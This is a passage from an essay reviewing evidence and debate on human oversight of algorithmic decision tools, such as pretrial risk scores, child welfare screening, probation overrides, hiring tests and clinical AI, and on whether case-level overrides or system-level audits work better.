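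Humans remain the default in three of the four cells. Where people and an algorithm would work together, Green wants experiments before launch. The first would involve members of the public, because such studies are quick and cheap, and later ones would involve the staff who would use the tool. After launch, the agency should keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the 41 policies required a pre-launch test of how well people and the algorithm work together.

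Bail is hard to place in the table. If the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, the decision is close to pure prediction and needs little discretion, but it needs much more if judges must also weigh a defendant's job, children or health. A legislature therefore has to settle what bail decisions are for before anyone can say how large a role an algorithm should have.

The table also sets a lower standard for unaided humans than for algorithms. An agency has to prove that an algorithm helps, but it can keep using human judgement alone without proving anything. Dawes would object that an algorithm that fails Green's test may still be better than the person who replaces it, since his evidence suggests that even a crude formula can beat experts who have the same information. Green could answer that a government needs stronger grounds to introduce a new form of power over people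 than to keep an existing one. That is a reasonable political principle, but it can make decisions less accurate, as happened in Flint.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments need both the ability to control algorithms and the legitimacy to do so. It calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". For example, a technically skilled audit office could enforce an objective that the public had rejected, and a city council could approve a tool that none of its members knew how to assess. Green himself says that properly involving the public remains an unsolved problem.

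### When the system fails one person

Neither version guarantees that anyone will look at a particular person's case. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Even if an audit had found the check to be 99 per cent accurate, that finding would not have helped Taylor.

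One reply is that individual review leaves most victims out. For every person who finds a helpful official, others may give up or never learn why they were refused, and repairing the background check would protect them all. Douek accepts that a single error can signal a wider failure, so an agency could use complaints to decide where to audit. But her doubts about appeals fit social media better than courts. She questions the value of reviewing a Facebook post six months later, when public attention has shifted, but a review still matters to someone who has spent those six months in jail.

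Huq replies that people should be able to challenge the algorithm in court. This would help Taylor if she could show that the background check fell below the required standard, but not if the check met the standard and her case was one of the errors that even a good system makes.

Dawes thought making exceptions could itself be unfair. If a university admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it has to reject somebody with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. This argument is good when places are limited. It is weaker in a bail court, where releasing one defendant does not require the judge to detain another, and it does not apply to Taylor's case, because Taylor only wanted the agency to use correct information.

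Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would supplement system-level control with an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. For factual errors, this fits easily with Dawes's division of labour. If a Kentucky defendant proved that she had a local address, the two points for an unverified one would come off her score, and nobody would have to override the score or guess whether she would return to court. The right would do less for a defendant who had missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital. His record would be accurate, so correcting the facts would not change his score unless the checklist included the reason for an absence.

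## Views that keep both kinds of oversight, and views that trust neither

A right to contest decisions adds some case-by-case review to a system that people mostly control at the system level. Other proposals combine the two kinds of oversight more fully. One assigns each kind to different people, and others keep overrides but limit who may make them or how often. Some campaigners reject all such arrangements for pretrial risk assessment because they think neither judges nor auditors can make the tools acceptable.

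### Three layers in a radiology department

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, so it includes case-level override. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many outputs and change the algorithm, the task or the way staff work. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The last two are forms of system-level control. In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

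One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a haemorrhage and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's worklist.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's output, the image and the patient's history | During every case | Override the output, get a second opinion, alert the surgeons |
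| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Retrain the tool, restrict its use or suspend it |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse events, departures from approved use | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

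Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool starts missing small bleeds on the scanner's images. A radiologist who spots one can correct the report and get the patient to a surgeon that night, while a monthly review would come too late for that patient. But she may see only two such misses in a month and put them down to chance. If nine colleagues also see two each, a safety team that looks at all twenty can tell that nearly all of them came from the new scanner, and the hospital can stop using the tool on its scans. The hospital has no power over other hospitals with the same scanner, but a regulator can order the vendor to retrain the tool for all of them, or withdraw its certification.

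The three layers depend on one another, however, so they don't give a hospital three independent chances to catch a mistake. The safety team learns about the missed bleeds largely because radiologists corrected them. If radiologists come to trust the tool and look less closely, they will correct it less often, and the monthly figures may improve while patients get worse care. Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregate figures can hide clinically important errors, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

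Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is therefore useful for planning. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, but they did not measure whether layered oversight does so.

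People in the real-time layer also have to decide what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with other approaches, such as focusing on borderline grades.

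### Rationing overrides

In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, the law professor Slobogin (2023) proposes that judges normally be required to follow a pretrial risk assessment. They would detain only defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, unless there was extremely persuasive evidence against its result. His examples are a defendant who has threatened to kill his wife if released, and one who missed court twice when he had no job or car but now has both. These facts are about as easy to check as Meehl's broken leg.

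The presumption would apply only to a well-validated tool. The tool must be trained on local data, periodically re-evaluated, well calibrated, and good at telling riskier defendants from safer ones.

Slobogin expects that judges who are free to ignore a tool will go back to detaining people. The Intercept reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Slobogin also cites early data on 2,298 arrests in San Francisco. The Public Safety Assessment recommended detaining 17 per cent of Black, 24 per cent of white and 9 per cent of Hispanic defendants, while judges detained 65, 58 and 52 per cent respectively. The judges were far harsher than the tool, but the data don't measure how many of the detentions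 were needless.

A rule weaker than a presumption may not constrain judges much. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* criticised draft rules that told courts to give a risk score "significant weight" but called it "not determinative". Upturn argued that this vague wording would let courts use the scores as they wished.

Slobogin's presumption would move much of the power from judges to whoever sets the threshold, which he would set high. On the Public Safety Assessment's scale of 1 to 6, he appears to count only 5 and 6 as high risk. In the developers' data, fewer than 30 per cent of people scoring below 5 missed court, and fewer than 30 per cent were rearrested. Slobogin argues that prolonged detention should require a level of risk close to the certainty police need to arrest someone. That standard is probable cause, which judges in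 one survey equated with about 45 per cent certainty. Validation studies cannot settle whether this threshold, or any other, is right.

The case for requiring judges to follow recommendations to detain is weaker. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct changed little.

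Slobogin's rule also treats all judges alike, although a minority of them predict misconduct better than the tool. In their earlier study of bail judges, Angelova and colleagues concluded that there may be no single correct policy on human oversight. They asked how courts could constrain the least skilled judges, but did not propose a rule. A court could assign cases at random and use their method to compare each judge with the tool. Judges who did better than the tool could then override it freely, and the rest would work under a presumption like Slobogin's.

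Such a court would have to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose 10 judges in 100 outperform the tool, and the court's test passes 80 per cent of them but also 20 per cent of the others. The court would grant discretion to 26 judges, 18 of whom do not outperform the tool. Angelova and colleagues faced this problem in their data. Before they corrected for statistical noise, the share of judges who seemed to do worse than the tool was well below their final estimate of 90 per cent.

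Many courts may lack the records to decide which judges should be allowed to override the algorithm. R Street Institute's *How Do We Judge the Judges?* found little data on whether any particular judge's discretion deserves deference, beyond bar association ratings of "qualified" or "not qualified". Letting only some judges override would also mean that two defendants with the same score faced different rules depending on their judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest instead giving the algorithm the private information that the best judges rely on, so that every defendant could benefit from it, whichever judge they got.

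A court could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who assigns scarce housing under a rule that favours the neediest household, even when another household would benefit more. The caseworker can override the rule only a fixed number of times over a series of decisions. The best policy is to use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it. Suppose one override and two decisions remain, and an override would help in half of all decisions, with an average gain of ten points when it does. Saving the override for the second decision is worth five points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first only for a gain of five or more. If a few rare cases offer very large gains, it is better to save overrides for them.

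A budget like this would encourage judges to save their overrides for broken-leg cases. But the model assumes the caseworker can see how much good each override would do. If a judge can't see this, a budget would reduce the number of bad overrides without making the remaining overrides better.

### Against the tools altogether

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, once endorsed pretrial risk assessment, but in February 2020 it announced that the tools could no longer be part of its reform efforts. In a paper that year, which Slobogin quotes, it said the tools add "a veneer of scientific objectivity and mathematical precision" to "very weak guesses about the future". Pilar Weiss, director of the Community Justice Exchange, another reform group, told The Intercept that risk assessment had in many places become "a totally political, manipulated, secret process".

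Some critics stop short of rejecting the tools outright. More than 100 organisations signed a 2018 letter, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, that set out their concerns and made six recommendations for reducing the harm. Green would ban police facial recognition regardless of oversight, but would not ban every risk score.

Opponents have reason to doubt that overrides protect defendants. According to The Intercept, a 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" rating and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Judges can also invoke scores selectively to justify punitive sanctions, as *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found from interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts.

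These opponents also object to system-level control, partly because of the data. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests can pass a validation study while overstating how often Black people offend. As the law professor Sandra Mayson told The Intercept, "Arrest is something the state does to you." The people who control a tool may also change its purpose. A bill in Kentucky would have required judges to detain everyone with a high score and ended the obligation to release people with low scores. It died in committee, but it shows how a legislature could use a tool meant to reduce detention to require it instead.

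Slobogin answers the charge of racial bias with a study of Cook County, Illinois, by the law professor Melissa Hamilton. Courts there detained 26.1 per cent of Black defendants and 17.9 per cent of white defendants before their first hearing, but scores on the Public Safety Assessment explained most of the gap. Slobogin adds that the tool's criminal history questions count convictions, not arrests. These points only partly answer the objection. A gap that the scores explain can still be unfair if unequal policing has inflated some people's scores, and convictions depend on whom the police arrest. Slobogin accepts that the factors in a tool could be racially problematic.

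Both sides agree that most people with high scores would do nothing violent if released. In Cook County, 99 per cent of released defendants whom the tool had rated high risk were not charged with a new violent crime. Slobogin cites a New Mexico study that put the false positive rate at 71 per cent even if courts detained only people with the top score. He concludes that courts should detain very few people, while opponents conclude that a score should not be a reason to detain anyone. Mayson thinks the tools can help set general policy, such as which kinds of defendants can go home without seeing a judge, but cannot identify enough risk in an individual case to justify detention.

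Many reformers would instead release the vast majority of defendants and require a full hearing before a court could jail anyone else. Each defendant at a hearing would have a lawyer who could obtain the prosecution's evidence and call witnesses. Sakira Cook of the Leadership Conference estimated that 95 per cent of people could safely go home before trial. Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard Law School, said that such hearings would make it "taxing to incarcerate someone". These reformers therefore want more human judgement in individual cases, based on proper evidence and without a risk score. Slobogin doubts that a fearful public would accept an end to pretrial detention, and points out that New York quickly rolled back its bail reform.

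### Where the views part

These views, and those that favour only one kind of oversight, differ on whether overrides improve accuracy. Even Green, who generally doubts that they do, acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. Parole officers in Georgia may seem to be another exception. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose risk scores were close to a threshold between levels of supervision. Of those whom officers supervised more closely than the tool recommended, 55 per cent were arrested again within three years, compared with 62 per cent of those supervised at the recommended level. Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to estimate the overrides' effect, and concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending while lenient ones made no significant difference.

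But closer supervision might reduce reoffending in anyone. To show that the officers picked the right people, a study would have to compare the results with those of other people who had similar scores and got the same amount of extra supervision. There are also reasons besides accuracy to allow discretion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, treats whether to allow it as partly a question of an institution's values, especially where personal trust matters.

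Scholars also disagree about whether evidence of bad overrides counts against human judgement about whole systems. Slobogin's proposal depends on officials choosing sensible thresholds, even though he distrusts judges' forecasts about individuals. Officials' choices clearly affect what happens to people, but that does not show that they choose well. McKay reports that Kentucky's 2011 recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent for defendants just below the threshold and changed nothing for those just above it. Albright attributes the increase to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant offended. In immigration cases, however, new recommendations led to more detention.

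Finally, the views differ on whether audits work in practice. Slobogin's presumption is only as reliable as the validation behind it, and selective grants need audits precise enough to evaluate an individual judge. Opponents of the tools doubt that outsiders will get access to the records. Hannah Sassaman, policy director at the Media Mobilizing Project, tried to build a database of how risk assessments operate across the United States, but the courts declined her requests for information. The Intercept reports that in some places not even the defendant's lawyer can see the score.

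## Evidence on overrides in medicine, prisons, hiring and child welfare

The easiest of these disagreements to test is whether overrides make forecasts more accurate. Much of the evidence comes from prison and probation services, where staff score a person's risk of reoffending and can then change the result. Researchers call this a clinical override, using "clinical" as psychologists in Meehl's tradition do, for any forecast, medical or not, that a person makes in their head instead of with a formula.

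*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) traces overrides to a 1990 proposal by researchers who favoured formulas but did not want to exclude professional judgement. A widely used Canadian questionnaire, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), still lets an officer move an offender up or down a risk category. Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) advises staff to depart from actuarial scores "judiciously" and within the structure set by policy.

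Official override rates omit some human influence. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system and found that some officers shaped the answers that went into a score. One officer in Virginia ignored whether a defendant's job was on the books because he thought the question was meant to measure how the defendant spent his time. Riley counts this as an override too, but it may leave no record, and the studies below count only formal changes to the result.

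### Three comparisons

Research on people and formulas makes three different comparisons:

- **Expert alone against formula.** A doctor and an equation each forecast the same patients' outcomes, and neither sees the other's answer.
- **Expert shown the formula against formula.** The doctor sees the equation's answer before deciding every case, and researchers compare the doctor's decisions with the equation's.
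- **Formula with overrides against formula.** The equation's answer stands unless the doctor changes it, and researchers compare the results before and after the changes.

An expert who is less accurate than an equation when working alone can still improve on the equation's results by overriding it occasionally. Suppose an equation is right about 80 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone is right about 70. If the doctor corrects the equation's errors on three patients because of decisive facts it leaves out, and accepts its answers for the rest, together they will be right about 83.

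The best-known evidence on experts working alone is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and four colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest roughly tied. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the subject, which counts against the hope that a personal meeting will reveal what a file leaves out.

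Grove's result is a good reason to use a formula if an agency must choose between a formula and expert judgment. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because the experts never saw the formula's answer.

### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Recent medical experiments mostly make the second comparison. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve the radiologists' accuracy, but access to the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

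In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an experiment in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who could consult it missed most of the possible benefit. But the doctors and the model had the same written facts, so the experiment excluded situations in which a doctor knows something the model does not.

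Doctors also fail to override when they should. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from GPT-4o on six cases. For half of the physicians, they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the physicians given error-free advice, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

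Developers have since replaced the AI systems in all three experiments with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. Doctors may still make the same mistakes, though. They discounted good advice in the first two experiments and accepted bad advice in the third, so telling them to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

### Overrides of recidivism scores

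Studies of probation and prison staff come closest to comparing the formula's accuracy with and without overrides. They usually measure this by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

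*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), an early large study, covered about 26,000 Canadian offenders whom staff had assessed with the LS/CMI. Officers overrode the tool for 35.1 per cent of people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1 per cent of everyone else, and mostly raised the risk level. The changed levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the originals.

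In 2018, Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found a different pattern of overrides among 3,646 Canadians rated with the same tool. Officers changed only 237 ratings and lowered more than they raised. Upward and downward overrides had different results, but accuracy among the changed cases fell overall.

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people supervised by American federal probation officers. The officers score each person on 15 risk factors and place them in one of four risk levels, then may change the level with a supervisor's approval. They changed it for 10.6 per cent of people, and about 99 per cent of the changes were upward. Among the people whose level changed, the AUC for arrest within two years fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

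| Study | People | Share overridden | Direction | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | About 26,000 | 35.1% for sex crimes, 15.1% for others | Mostly upward | Worse on every measure |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Worse among changed cases |
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | About 99% upward | AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among changed cases |

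Later Canadian studies mostly had similar results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that Ontario staff overrode 15.4 per cent of ratings and raised the risk level in 94.1 per cent of those cases. These overrides generally made prediction worse. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young offenders in Quebec. Youth workers overrode about a third of the ratings, raising 181 and lowering 19. The overrides did not significantly change accuracy.

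The federal average combines two kinds of override. In nearly half of the overrides, officers applied a policy that let them raise the risk level of people convicted of sex offences whatever their score. Officers put 93 per cent of this group in the top level, and the AUC for the group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A fall was almost inevitable, because a scale that puts nearly everyone at the same level can't rank them. When officers used their own discretion, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

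So the worst damage in the largest study came from a blanket policy about a category of offender, which officers applied with little regard to individual differences. The policy may also have had an aim that the AUC figures don't measure. They count arrests for any offence, while a probation service might watch sex offenders closely because it especially fears one rare and serious kind of offence. That would be a disagreement about the objective, which the AUC for all arrests can't settle.

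Discretionary overrides did less harm, but they don't seem to have relied on decisive facts that the tool lacked either. Officers most often cited substance abuse, followed by mental health problems, non-compliance and a history or risk of violence. Cohen and colleagues point out that the tool's own questions already cover some of the common reasons. An officer who raises someone's risk level for drug use after the tool has added points for it counts the same fact twice.

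The arrest figures suggest that many of these increases were mistaken. Among people with discretionary overrides, the tool had originally rated 4,426 as low/moderate risk, and police arrested 20.6 per cent of them within two years. After the overrides, 5,169 people were rated low/moderate. The tool had rated most of them low, and police arrested only 7.6 per cent of them, close to the 7.4 per cent rate for everyone in the override group whom the tool had rated low.

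As in the Georgia parole study, closer supervision may also have prevented some offences. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15 per cent under both the original and the changed levels, but it could not have differed, because both sets of levels describe the same 27,480 people. The study shows that the changed levels were poor at ranking people by what happened next, but it does not show how many overrides were wrong when officers made them.

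### Hiring managers and heart patients

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li dealt with the missing comparison in another way in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, where staff turnover is high. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire anyone they chose. New hires stayed about 15 per cent longer once a firm began testing.

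Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often chose an applicant rated yellow over an available green hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made these exceptions because they spotted something the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed at least as long. Some firms later hired greens whom a manager had first passed over, and these workers also tended to stay longer than the yellows whom managers had preferred.

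The study compares real hires, so it does not depend on guesses about how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Its weak point is that it judges hires only by length of employment. A manager might choose a yellow applicant who works faster but leaves sooner, and that choice would look like a mistake. Hoffman, Kahn and Li checked output per hour where they had the data, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher output.

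In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied doctors' departures from a simple formula for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Guidelines therefore based treatment recommendations on a score that gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke.

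Some doctors who depart from this guideline may never have heard of it, in which case they are not overriding it. To separate them from doctors who knew the guideline, Abaluck and colleagues searched doctors' notes in the American veterans' health system for each doctor's first mention of the score. After that mention, prescribing moved closer to the guideline, but many departures remained. The researchers then used data from randomised trials to estimate which patients gained most from treatment. Measurable differences in benefit did not justify the departures. They estimated that strict adherence would prevent 24 per cent more strokes, a much larger gain than from making more doctors aware of the guideline.

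Some departures may still have been right for reasons the trials did not record, such as a patient's repeated falls or refusal of the drug. Those reasons would have to be common and well chosen to offset so many strokes.

### The broken tool in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence for overrides comes from an accident at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. In August 2016 the county gave the hotline's call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses public records to estimate whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another call, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

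For some time, a technical fault made database queries return zeros where a family had a history. As a result, the tool showed the wrong score for some families, although most scores were correct or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

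The tool influenced which calls the screeners investigated, although they investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, according to the corrected data, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff also did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls it labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time they declined to investigate. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated calls that should have been labelled mandatory about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed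 foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

The outcomes of the visits that followed support the screeners' choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15 per cent of the others.

This is good evidence that people can protect families from a faulty algorithm. But De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an error as a gap between the displayed score and the tool's own corrected score, so the screeners were recovering what a working tool would have shown them. The study does not establish that they could improve on a working tool. The data on opened cases go a little further, since they reflect what social workers found on a visit, but opening a case is another human decision, and the data don't cover families nobody visited.

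Screeners also corrected the tool's errors unevenly. They clearly corrected scores that were too high only among the highest scores. Human review was therefore less likely to help a family whose mid-range score was too high than a child wrongly scored as safe.

The evidence on racial bias is another reason to keep the screeners. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a separate analysis of the tool, which found that following its scores alone would have produced racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias through overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead examined whether introducing the tool had changed racial gaps in investigations, and found no significant effect.

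### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool that was working properly. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for only some families, chosen at random, and were free to disregard it. The trial covered 4,681 children.

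Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small and barely statistically significant change (p = 0.046). The number of children with extremely high values on the index fell by about 60 per cent, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. They seem to have used the score as a prompt to look harder at what had changed in a family.

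The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, which is not one of the three comparisons above. Law and practicality ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better on both child safety and fairness. That conclusion depends on modelling, whereas the evidence that injuries fell comes from random assignment. A county can therefore be fairly confident in giving its staff the score, but less confident that it should always let them override it.

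### Why the results differ

The workers in Colorado knew what the current call alleged, but the algorithm's inputs left this out and came mostly from the family's past contact with child welfare. A child with no history could therefore get a low score the morning after a clear report of sexual abuse. Allegheny's screeners also heard the call, and they could look up the correct records when a score was faulty. By contrast, federal probation officers often cited facts that their tool had already counted, and the doctors in Goh's experiment had only the written case.

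People also appear to be much better at catching factual errors in the data than at forecasting more accurately than the formula, which fits Dawes's view that experts are good at selecting and coding information. For example, they can check the facts when a database shows no past investigations for a family with a thick file. But if they decide that a drug user will reoffend, despite a score that already reflects the drug use, they need a better forecast than the formula's.

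Limited capacity may also have made child welfare teams more careful about overrides. Both agencies investigated a roughly constant share of calls, so a team that added one family usually had to leave out another. Federal officers, by contrast, could raise one person's risk level without lowering anyone else's, and they almost never lowered one. This explanation is only plausible, because no study has varied the limit while holding everything else constant.

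Some overrides in corrections were probably never meant as forecasts. Frechette and Lussier examined 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that overrides arise when officers see a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how the service needs to manage them. A senior manager told Parent and colleagues that youth workers used overrides to adjust how intensively they worked with a young person. If a worker raises a boy's risk level to get him more frequent meetings, and he stays out of trouble, the override will count as a bad prediction in a validation study. An agency could avoid this by recording risk and level of service separately, so staff could change the service without altering the forecast.

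Experience may also matter. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after its launch would catch as many errors. They also think it may have helped that the tool showed screeners only a score. If it had listed its inputs, screeners might have noticed the fault, but they might equally have decided they didn't need to open the original files.

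## Evidence on overrides by bail judges

A federal probation officer who raised someone's risk level may have forecast badly, or may have wanted more people under close supervision. These explanations are easier to tell apart in bail courts, because the courts decide thousands of similar cases, assign them to judges almost at random, and learn within months whether the people they released stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges in one such court with the tool they were overriding, and found that most forecast worse than the tool. A randomised trial in Wisconsin appears to show the opposite, but it makes the comparison differently.

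### How many people to release, and which ones

The court is in a large mid-Atlantic city, and the data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

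Judges may override the tool for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Per 1,000 defendants, that is roughly 100 extra detentions and 85 extra releases. These nearly cancel out, so the judges as a group released almost the same share of defendants as the tool recommended (83 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent), but not all the same people.

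Individual judges differed much more, with release rates from just above 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

judge's result = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share of defendants, lowest risk first

Misconduct again covers missed court dates and new arrests. A positive result means the judge did worse than the tool. In the earlier example of ten defendants, Judge Ames, who only wanted to release more defendants, scores zero. Judge Boyd, who disagreed with the tool's ranking, scores about +17 percentage points, because two of the six defendants Boyd released missed court, compared with one of six under the tool's ranking.

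The measure assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who frees a risky defendant so that the defendant can look after a baby would score worse, even though the decision had nothing to do with forecasting. Because this city's rules forbid such exceptions, the assumption is more reasonable here than in sentencing.

### Using the rota to fill in missing outcomes

The selective labels problem arises here too, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge detained. The court's rota helps to solve this problem. Judges take turns on shifts around the clock, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are about equally likely to get any of several judges. Judges working similar shifts therefore see similar defendants.

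If every judge released everyone whom the tool recommended releasing, each should see about the same misconduct rate among these defendants. The cases of a single judge who did so would therefore be enough to estimate the rate for the whole group, since no outcomes would be missing. Many judges came close to doing this. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a line to the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for the group. The same method gave 14.7 per cent for all defendants.

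They repeated this with stricter and looser cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool at every release rate from just under 70 per cent to 100 per cent. They could then compare each judge with the tool.

The method depends on extending a line slightly beyond the data. A more cautious version extends it only as far as the most lenient judge and makes best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. Without the rota, the researchers could have said only that the share was between 0 and 98 per cent.

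### Worse than a lottery

At the same release rate, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than among those the tool would release, with a standard error of 0.5. If judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, about 17 more people would miss court or be arrested again than if the tool had chosen which 700 to release. At the city's actual release rate of 83 per cent, the difference would be about 20 people.

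Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants at random. The lottery figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent or well above 90 per cent. The estimates of 2.4 points and 69 per cent come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeated the 90 and 10 per cent estimates in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and again found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

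One clue to why experienced judges did worse than a lottery is that the defendants released by more lenient judges did not have higher misconduct rates. If all the judges had released the safest defendants first, the more lenient ones would have also released riskier people, and the misconduct rates among their defendants would have been higher.

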